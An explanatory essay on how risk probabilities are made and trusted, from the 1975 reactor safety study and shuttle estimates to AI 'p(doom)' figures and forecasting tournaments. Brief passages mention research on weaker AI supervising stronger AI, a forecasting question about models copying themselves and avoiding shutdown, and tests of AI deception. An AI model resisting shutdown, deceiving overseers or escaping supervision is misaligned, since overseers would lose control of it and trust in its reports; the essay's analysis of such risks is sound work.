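In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission faced growing opposition to nuclear power. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, an internal study finished in 1965 had found that an accident at a large reactor could kill up to 45,000 people, and the commission kept the study from the public until campaigners forced its release in 1973. It concentrated on how bad an accident could be, and the same accident would sound much less alarming with a low probability attached.

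In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to estimate one. He proposed using fault trees to combine the probabilities of many component failures, which nobody had done for a whole nuclear plant. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, was persuaded but wondered whether they dared attempt such a study before they really knew how (American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

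The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Few people read the whole report. Its executive summary answered questions such as whether a power plant could explode like an atom bomb. It put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, against one in two million for lightning. Putting the two risks on the same scale was persuasive, but the reactor figure counted only early deaths and left out cancers that would appear years later.

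In 1971 officials concluded, from general safety considerations, that the worst class of accident was too improbable to discuss in a plant's environmental statement. Soon after the study appeared, these statements began to cite it, although, as an NRC document points out, it could not have been the basis for a conclusion reached in 1971. The statement for the Diablo Canyon plant in California, quoted in another NRC document, went further and said the study had found the risk "acceptably low". An engineer can calculate that a risk is low, but whether it is acceptable depends on what people will tolerate in exchange for electricity.

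The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method but, according to an NRC history, attacked "indefensible" calculations and a summary whose "soothing tones" ignored the uncertainty. Lewis explained the main point in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. His group had no reason to think that Rasmussen's team had put the risk too high or too low, but was sure that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty.

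Understating the margin of error can matter as much as an error in the estimate itself. Suppose a team puts the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year and says the true rate is within a factor of five either way. With 100 reactors, that means a meltdown every 40 to 1,000 years on average. If the margin should have been a factor of 50, the range is four to 10,000 years. The best estimate is the same, but a government might reasonably build reactors in the first case and hesitate in the second.

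In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a new policy statement (Hendrie 1979). The NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary, called the study's peer review inadequate, and accepted the criticism of the study's absolute risk figures. It also told its staff to review past and pending licensing decisions.

Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the study's reputation recovered. It had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both had contributed to the accident. Rasmussen's fault trees had therefore been useful, but the accident did not confirm the estimate of one in 20,000. American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years by then, so at that rate the chance of a meltdown was at most about 2.5%. The accident was, if anything, weak evidence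 that the rate was higher. However, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of four.

Much of this fits Porter's account. A distrusted agency commissioned a calculation, and officials quoted the result to strangers who could not assess it. But Rasmussen's team had published its fault trees and inputs, so reviewers could find particular mistakes, which gave the regulator specific reasons to back down.

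### The space shuttle

NASA's managers arrived at a very low number with much less calculation. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

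This could be checked against earlier flights. A range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground, had looked at nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about one in 24. Feynman thought that mature rockets might fail one time in 50, and that with special care NASA might get below one in 100. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people and the earlier rockets had not, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They had turned a requirement for how safe the shuttle needed to be into an estimate of how safe it was.

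Feynman also asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight from being completed. Two engineers put it at about one in 200, and the third at one in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said the engine was 100% reliable, then changed this to 100% "minus epsilon", and finally put epsilon at one in 100,000.

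NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two, or about one in 68. Two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but if the risk had been one in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing even one shuttle in 135 flights would have been about 0.1%.

The case fits Porter's account only in part. The low figure had the form of a calculated risk, and NASA used it in a safety analysis for launches carrying plutonium, where outsiders needed reassurance. But it didn't come from a rule that anyone else could have applied, and it prevailed inside NASA because managers outranked engineers. Distrust doesn't always lead an agency to calculate, either. In the 1960s a contractor estimated that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home was below 5%. According to Trudy Bell and Karl Esch in *IEEE Spectrum* (1989), NASA's administrator feared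 that such numbers could do harm if they became public, and stopped the work.

### From gut feeling to policy argument

Geoffrey Hinton's p(doom) of 10 to 20% has an even less formal origin. In a question-and-answer session in 2024, he said that he thought the risk was above 50%, but gave 10 to 20% to account for the opinions of people he knew. If those people have also adjusted their figures towards his, anyone who averages the published estimates will count some opinions several times.

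When Axios listed Hinton's range with the others in September 2026, it said that there is no scientific way to determine the odds and quoted Hinton's remark to CNN that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling". However, a reader can easily copy "Hinton: 10 to 20%" into a slide or a speech without the remark.

Suppose an analyst then multiplies the middle of the range, 15%, by the world's eight billion people. The result, 1.2 billion expected deaths, would justify almost any spending on prevention. The multiplication is correct, but Hinton did not say 15%, and the list does not make clear whether he meant that everyone would die. The analyst's whole case still depends on Hinton's gut feeling, but a minister who reads only the conclusion would have no reason to suspect that.

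The minister may also misunderstand the number. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan bewildered experts when she offered her 15% as a sign of optimism. They write that her figure is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their limit at about 0.015%, or one in 6,700. They give no method for choosing that limit, but they are explaining how they would use the word "techno-optimist" rather than estimating the danger. In their view, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. If so, an official who hears that someone's p(doom) is 15% may learn little more than that the person is worried.

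Repetition can make a number more credible without making it more accurate. The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people in future tournaments will start from the published medians and adjust them slightly, because they will expect everyone else to do the same. The estimates might then converge, and an outsider could mistake that convergence for growing knowledge.

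### Probabilities in journals and online communities

Academic papers contain many such figures too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases for peer-reviewed work on existential risk from AI and found 233 items. After they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, 81 remained, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. They report that calculations of probabilities, thresholds and dates are "very widespread" in these papers, but do not say how many of the 81 contain one.

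The estimates that Bareis and colleagues cite measure very different things. One paper speculates that AI systems built around language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Another gives a 5% chance that human-level AI will arrive within a few years, and assumes that it will be an existential risk as soon as it exists. A third argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues call such calculations "technologies of distance", a phrase they take from Porter. They think that a number conveys precision and impartiality, and that it turns the person who offers it into an "expert" on the future. They also argue that anyone who claims to have found a way to cut the risk by a certain percentage is implicitly demanding action.

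This reading of the papers is plausible, but the review did not test it on readers. A researcher could check whether numbers have this effect by giving one group of officials a paper with its probabilities and another group the same paper with the probabilities put into words, then comparing how much each group trusts it. The sample also leaves out blogs, books and interviews, where much of the debate takes place. Some of the 81 papers are critical of the practice. The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, disputes the assumptions about accelerating growth behind forecasts of superintelligence.

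*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes the community that produces many of these estimates as overlapping groups of people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future. These groups develop ideas about AI and recruit others at the same time. The paper identifies four activities in which they do this: forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and online forums and career advice. The Future Fund's contest combined several of these, since one entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used a survey of related online communities.

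Narayanan and Kapoor use this research to explain why the AI safety community gives forecasts a standing that other scientists would sooner give to peer review. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way for members to show their commitment. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. Climate scientists also train together, read the same papers and share a sense of urgency, and they are right about warming. But they can check their models against measured temperatures, and a group without such a check has no comparable way to find out that its shared opinion is wrong.

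### Where Porter's account fits badly

The engineers and accountants Porter describes gained authority by following rules. In his interview with Florin, he says people expect an objective measurement to come out the same whichever expert makes it. No one expects this of p(doom). There is no rule for estimating it, so Yampolskiy can say 99.99% and Musk about 20% without either of them breaking one.

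Much of an estimate's weight therefore comes from the person who gives it. Axios lists its figures by name, and the list would be almost worthless without the names. Readers care about Hinton's range because he won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI. Porter suggests defining an elite as the people "entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest", and someone whose gut feeling makes the news has a good deal of that discretion. The accountants, by contrast, had to give up their opinions to keep their numbers credible.

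A statement can also gain authority without containing a probability. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and many other well-known researchers signed it. Bareis and colleagues report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September. The statement gained authority from its signatories and from listing AI with two familiar dangers, which presented the three as comparable.

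Porter also thinks that informal judgement works best within close-knit groups, and that explicit numbers are for dealing with strangers. The AI safety community uses numbers among its own members, who often know one another's definitions and can ask about them. But outsiders who see the same figures may wrongly assume that someone calculated them.

Superforecasters seem closer to Porter's model, because their authority comes from a public record of accuracy. But Narayanan and Kapoor show that such a record may be weak evidence of how well someone forecasts rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts except that she never goes below 1%. She would give 1% to a danger with a true chance of one in a million, which is 10,000 times too high. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%,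 it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would come out ahead on one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion on another. A contest with only rare events would need far fewer, but forecasters don't earn their reputations in such contests.

In May 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. He said it was not enough for them to feel good about their systems. He hoped that agreement among several companies' calculations would create the political will for international safety rules. His proposal is much closer to what Porter describes, and his reasoning resembles that of the officials who wanted uniform methods after the Kings River dispute. Since the public can't rely on the companies' good intentions, the companies should have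 to show how they reached their numbers.

There is no agreed method for calculating the Compton constant. Tegmark and three MIT colleagues modelled how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, using four simple games. When the stronger system had a 400-point advantage on the rating scale used in chess, supervision succeeded between about 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. Tegmark put the Compton constant above 90%. Using the game results to estimate the risk to humanity requires a series of judgements, and a company that wanted a lower figure could make different ones. If each company chose its own method, the results would probably conflict, as the two agencies' did in California, except that no company would have a rival's incentive to argue for a higher number.

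The name comes from Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, who discussed the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere with the novelist Pearl Buck. In her 1959 account, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and calculation showed that it was slightly less. The *Guardian*'s report of Tegmark's proposal gave the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that the calculations had shown ignition to be impossible, not merely improbable. It is therefore possible that nobody calculated the probability Buck reported, although the story is the best-known example of calculating a risk before going ahead.

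### Low numbers and zero

The most misleading figures in the reactor and shuttle cases were reassuring ones. Stirling argues that simple risk numbers offer a sense of stability, which appeals to people who want business to continue as usual. He also argues that interested parties have strong incentives to choose assumptions that produce the number they want. This applies to companies that build AI at least as much as to people who campaign against it.

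The authority of low estimates of AI risk also depends on the standing of the people who give them. Yann LeCun says that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Like Hinton's range, his comparison carries weight because it comes from a celebrated AI researcher. The comparison is also a rather weak form of commensuration, since estimates of the chance of nuclear war differ by a factor of ten or more. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". This amounts to giving that scenario a probability of zero, but people could still lose control of AI, or use it to kill one another, without the AI deciding anything.

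No estimate is more confident than zero, though it can sound like a refusal to speculate. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the odds, and zero multiplied by anything is zero, so no evidence could change the mind of someone who really held that view. One standard scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says zero about something that then happens, but someone who says zero in an interview faces no such penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor think this penalty encourages unsure forecasters to choose the high end of their range.

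"Non-zero," by contrast, is too vague. Axios began its article by reporting that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That would be true whether the chance were 50% or one in a trillion.

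## Whether stating a number improves reasoning

Calling the chance of extinction "non-zero" is almost certainly correct, but too vague for a minister to use. Defenders of explicit estimates think most words for probability have the same fault. They accept that a number can mislead, but argue that the usual alternative is a vaguer guess that nobody can check.

### The case for explicit estimates

Decisions depend on probabilities even when nobody states them. A government that spends nothing on preventing a disaster is acting as if the disaster were improbable or the spending useless. This is the practical point of the Bayesian argument about bets. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger says that congressional hearings and workshops on AI assume the risks are big enough to matter for policy, but speakers rarely state the probability they are starting from. His institute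 published its tournament forecasts partly so that people could say whether they were more or less worried than the participants and what they thought the participants had missed. Karger compares this to the regular surveys of forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment, which economists have used since the 1960s to see when expectations change.

People need probabilities for one-off events as well as repeatable ones. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that decisions to raise the minimum wage, reduce a nuclear stockpile or negotiate a trade deal with China also depend on beliefs about the future. Some people doubt that a unique event can have a probability, while others reply that every event is unique in some way.

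Scott Alexander's essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* explains why the belief should be stated as a percentage. He imagines a team of experts reporting on whether people can land on Mars by 2050. The team could say "very unlikely", but that would also describe a landing on Pluto, or a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which would break the known laws of physics. If the team invents more phrases to separate these cases, it creates a clumsy substitute for percentages. A space agency might also want to act differently at 5% and at 25%, though people would call both "unlikely".

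Some critics say that too little is known about AI for stating a number to help. Alexander answers that someone who knew nothing should say 50%, and that anyone who finds 50% absurd must know something, such as that most inventions have not destroyed the world. The 50% is arbitrary, since an equally ignorant person could divide the future into extinction, stagnation and prosperity and give each a third. But his main point does not depend on that figure. People do have some evidence and weigh it somehow, and a number shows what they concluded.

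He also rejects the complaint that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. In his view, a probability is the result of someone's reasoning, whether good or bad. Telling a sceptic that Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe is like telling them that climatologists believe in global warming. Neither statement is an argument, but from either one the sceptic learns that somebody who knows the subject has found some arguments convincing. The comparison slightly overstates how much one expert's p(doom) should persuade a sceptic, because climatologists largely agree with one another, whereas a sceptic who should move towards Bengio's estimate should also move towards Yann LeCun's much lower one.

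Toby Ord claims only that the figures in *The Precipice* have the right order of magnitude. Even so, his table shows differences in risk that would be hard to convey with adjectives. He puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, and the risk from nuclear war at 1,000 times the risk from asteroids.

Numbers also show changes of opinion that words can hide. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. In the same period, newspaper readers could find commentators who thought an invasion unlikely and officials who called it a distinct possibility. They had to work out for themselves whether the danger was growing.

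### What people hear in a word

In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent of the CIA what odds they had in mind. Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%, according to his own account, quoted by the trade website Commsrisk. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the analysts who had agreed on the wording what each of them had meant by it. Their answers ranged from a 20% chance of an attack to an 80% chance.

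*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a more serious misunderstanding. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. In their written advice to President Kennedy, they said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this expected readers to take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. We can't know whether he would have cancelled the invasion if he had seen "30%", but he would at least have known what his advisers thought.

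Organisations have tried to make verbal probabilities less vague by publishing tables that define them numerically. In NATO's 2016 standard, "unlikely" means 10 to 40% and "highly unlikely" means less than 10%. These tables help less than hoped, because people tend to attach their own meanings to the words even with a table in front of them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, compared four ways of presenting such phrases in an online experiment with 924 people. Readers' interpretations came closer to the official definitions when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase in the text.

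Words are worst at distinguishing small probabilities. Ear, nose and throat surgeons usually describe the risks of an operation in words, but laypeople who tried to put ten such risks into words could not find phrases that distinguished them all. On NATO's scale, Ord's estimates of one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in a million for asteroids are both "highly unlikely".

Words are also better than numbers at conveying advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments on how people react to forecasts in each form. The second found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the opposite. "There is a serious risk of extinction" implies that a minister should act, but a minister who reads "there is a 2% chance of extinction" still has to decide whether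 2% is too much. Numbers are therefore better for keeping an estimate separate from a recommendation, although the estimate still depends on a choice about what counts as a catastrophe.

In the same experiments, using a number instead of words did not always make a forecaster more credible. When an event that forecasters had called improbable happened, those who had used a number kept more of their credibility. When it did not happen, those who had used words were seen as more credible. For events that forecasters had called probable, the format made no difference.

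### What rounding costs

Vague language could in principle make forecasts more accurate. If experts tend to be overconfident, replacing someone's 97% with "likely" might correct the error. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments run for an American intelligence research agency. The 380 questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would explode a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

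The forecasters had answered in percentages. To imitate forecasts chosen from a list of phrases, Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. They then compared the scores before and after. Their main measure was the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.4², or 0.16, if the event happens and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't.

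The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, and so the loss of accuracy, for each style of wording.

| Wording | Bins | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We assess" or "we judge" | 2 | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| Seven phrases with equal ranges | 7 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Seven official US phrases (2015) | 7 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

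The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding to two bins changes the 2% to 25% and the score to 0.0625, about 156 times as bad.

For most forecasters, using the official phrases reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The study is therefore strong evidence against using "we judge" but only weak evidence against using a short list of phrases with agreed ranges. However, the test favored words because it assumed that every reader would know each phrase's range and take its midpoint, which Kennedy certainly didn't do.

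Alexander claims that the difference is informative when a superforecaster says 23% instead of 20%. Friedman and colleagues could not confirm precision that fine. On their deliberately cautious test, the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. Forecasters did better if they had been in a team or had taken an hour's training in probability. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill.

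Most estimates of existential risk would fall in the lowest of seven equal bins, which runs from 0 to about 14%. Rounding to the bin's midpoint would turn Ord's estimates of one in ten for AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in a million for asteroids into the same number, about 7%, so it matters whether people can make useful distinctions between probabilities this low.

Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The published results clearly show this for superforecasters, whose Brier scores in the lowest bin got 86% worse on average after rounding. The result is mixed for forecasters as a whole, since rounding made their average score in that bin 3.4% worse but slightly improved the median. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average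 and the median, because many people who said "almost no chance" would have been more accurate if they had said 7%.

The forecasts were also short-range, made on average 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show what happens with forecasts that look several years ahead. They didn't test whether anyone can tell a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance. Their study shows that ordinary people's percentages contain information about elections and ceasefires, but it gives much less reason to trust fine distinctions between the probabilities of very unlikely dangers.

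### Can anything prove a p(doom) wrong?

Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* argues that nothing could correct a p(doom) the way death records could correct a mortality estimate. In 1662, John Graunt used London parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, anyone could have corrected him from the same records. But someone who gives a p(doom) of 30% can point to the other 70% if AI turns out well, or say they warned us if it turns out badly. The essay concludes that a p(doom) describes the speaker's state of mind and conveys nothing about the world.

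One reply is that a single forecast of a ceasefire can't be proved wrong either. If a forecaster gives it a 17% chance and it happens, the forecaster may just have been unlucky. But we can check whether about 17% of the events to which they give a 17% chance happen. Alexander imagines two oil companies, one that takes its probabilities for political events from Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, and one that picks numbers at random. The first would make better decisions over the years, and he thinks this is all anyone should mean by calling 17% "the chance" of an event.

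Cosmos Institute accepts the reply for ceasefires but not for extinction. Forecasters build their records on questions that close within months and resemble earlier events, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. Alexander agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI less firmly than probabilities about an impeachment, but he still gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity this century and treats it as the same kind of number. Samotsvety's success with impeachments is not evidence that anybody's 20% for extinction is accurate, even if both are the same kind of belief.

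The essay's claim that no outcome could settle which of two estimates was right is too strong, however. Whether an outcome can do so depends on the size of the estimates and on whether they come with a date. Suppose three people put the chance of extinction by 2040 at 1%, 30% and 99%, and humanity survives. The first person gave survival a 99% chance and the second gave it 70%, a ratio of only 1.4, so the outcome barely helps us choose between them. The third gave survival a 1% chance, which makes the ratio between the first and third 99, and we would have good reason to stop listening to the third person. We can't apply this test to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, but only because the estimate, as Axios reports it, has no date.

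Low estimates can't be tested like that, so their defenders have to rely on intermediate predictions. Cosmos Institute recommends testing narrower claims, such as whether a training method makes AI systems deceptive, or whether bad behaviour learned in one task spreads to others. It doubts that such results can support a probability of extinction. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists had models that connected hospital admissions to deaths, and could check them against actual deaths. No comparable model connects a laboratory test of deception to human extinction.

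Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They support forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a relevant record, but warn that a milestone precise enough to forecast may not mean much. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little bearing on policy.

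Forecasters can partly connect their estimates to evidence by saying in advance how an intermediate result would change them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its worried and sceptical groups to do this. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar independent body would conclude by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said that, if it happened, they would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 1%.

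The sceptics' answers also imply what their estimate should be if it doesn't happen. Today's estimate must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by the probability of each outcome, so 0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x*, and *x* is about 0.09%. Their estimate would then barely change, which explains why even the best question was expected to close so little of the gap between the groups. The sceptics had still named a result that would raise their estimate tenfold, which someone who says only that the risk is "overblown" has not done.

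### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked some of the intermediate predictions from its 2022 tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, announced in September 2025, covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI benchmarks. Three asked about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which an AI system did in July 2025.

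The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which overstates the evidence because the questions weren't independent. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes. The evidence still favours the experts, but much less strongly.

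The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for these two climate technologies.

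Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute also tested two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

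None of this shows whose estimate of extinction risk was better, since the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried than the rest. Someone who underestimated the speed of AI progress should probably expect powerful systems to arrive sooner, and that affects the danger. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk rose about fourfold when they assumed AGI by 2070. A superforecaster surprised by the mathematics Olympiad result might reasonably raise their estimate by as much, and it would still be well below the experts'. The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful systems would do, which the Olympiad result can't settle.

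More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he hasn't.

### How long it takes to catch an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1% and so overestimates every risk less likely than that. They estimate that distinguishing her from a perfect forecaster would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

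A footnote gives the reasoning, using ε for the floor, which here is 0.01. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor affects only a fraction ε of the events. On those events, the perfect forecaster's average advantage under the logarithmic score is proportional to ε, so over all events it is proportional to ε². Luck adds a variance of about 0.1 to the score for each forecast. After *N* forecasts, the typical error in the average is √(0.1/*N*), which falls below ε² only when *N* reaches around 1/ε⁴, or 100 million. Under the Brier score, the advantage is proportional to ε³, so *N* must reach around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

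But Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. Nearly all the luck in the comparison comes from the chance that one forecaster gets a run of near-certainties and the other a run of coin tosses. Tournaments usually give everybody the same questions, so the two forecasters would give identical answers, and get identical scores, on 99% of them.

The figures for shared questions below are an original calculation from Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions and do not appear in their essay. Under the logarithmic score, the difference between the two forecasters' scores on a shared question has a mean of about ε²/4 and a variance of about ε²/4. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster is ahead, the expected lead after *N* questions must be 1.645 times its standard deviation:

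*N* × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(*N* × ε²/4)

This gives *N* ≈ 10.8/ε², or about 100,000 questions. For the Brier score, the mean difference is about ε³/3 and the variance about ε⁴/3, so it needs about 80,000 questions and no longer does worse.

*N* falls much further, to about 10.8/ε, if the organisers ask only about events whose true probability is below the floor.

| Questions | Lowest forecast | Number needed (logarithmic score) |
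|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, probabilities from 0 to 100% | 1% | about 100 million |
| Shared, probabilities from 0 to 100% | 1% | about 100,000 |
| Shared, all probabilities below 1% | 1% | about 1,000 |
| Shared, all probabilities below one in a million | One in a million | about 10 million |

The third row is easy to check roughly. If 1,000 independent events have probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five of them should happen. The forecaster who never goes below 1% expects ten. Seeing only five would suggest that this forecaster's probabilities are too high, but it wouldn't be conclusive.

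A still smaller test would separate the two forecasters Narayanan and Kapoor use to introduce the problem. One gives AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other gives it one in a million. If each forecaster repeated their estimate for 300 similar but independent questions, and 1% were correct every time, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the events happened (0.99^300). So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that nobody could ever detect this kind of exaggeration when it is that large and there are enough comparable questions.

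Collecting those questions is harder than scoring them. The tournaments that Friedman and colleagues studied produced 380 questions in four years, about events of all probabilities. Organisers could probably collect 1,000 about unlikely events such as coups, epidemics and market crashes, and it would be useful to know which forecasters overestimate those risks. But someone who has learned not to overestimate the chance of a coup may still overestimate or underestimate the danger from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point separately, and it is a better argument than their one about scoring. Their scoring argument is still strong for the smallest probabilities, because nobody could write the ten million questions needed to test whether a forecaster's "one in a million" is too high.

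### What has to be correct

Some benefits of a stated number don't depend on its accuracy. Kennedy would have understood his advisers better if they had written "30%", even if the true chance of success was 5%. AI Impacts could show that mentioning a loss of control raised researchers' median estimate from 5% to 10% only because the researchers had answered in numbers. Those answers would be inconsistent whatever the real risk was. An institute that repeats a survey can also learn that its panel has become more worried without knowing whether the panel is right.

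Stating numbers can also help people find where they disagree, even if the numbers are inaccurate. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a forum post, recommends asking someone for their number mainly because the next question is "why?" The post's author gives about 80% and admits to being poorly calibrated on such matters, but this doesn't prevent that conversation. The post also says that an employee of a leading AI company who answers below 1% probably doesn't know the arguments. That inference requires a correct number to compare the answer with. The superforecasters spent months hearing the arguments, and their median for extinction by AI was 0.38%.

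Other uses need a number that is roughly right. Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus quotes in *p(doom)*, suggests first deciding at what probabilities a policy would change. If a government would do the same thing at any risk between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate lies in that range, it has no reason to refine the estimate. Marcus agrees that a rough figure is worth having, and says that imprecision is no excuse for doing nothing. Englander's approach works well when the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. But if a measure is justified only when the risk is above 0.5%, the tournament's experts, who put the risk at 3%, would support it, and the superforecasters, who put it at 0.38%, would not. The government then has to know which group is nearer the truth, and the tournament's results so far don't show this.

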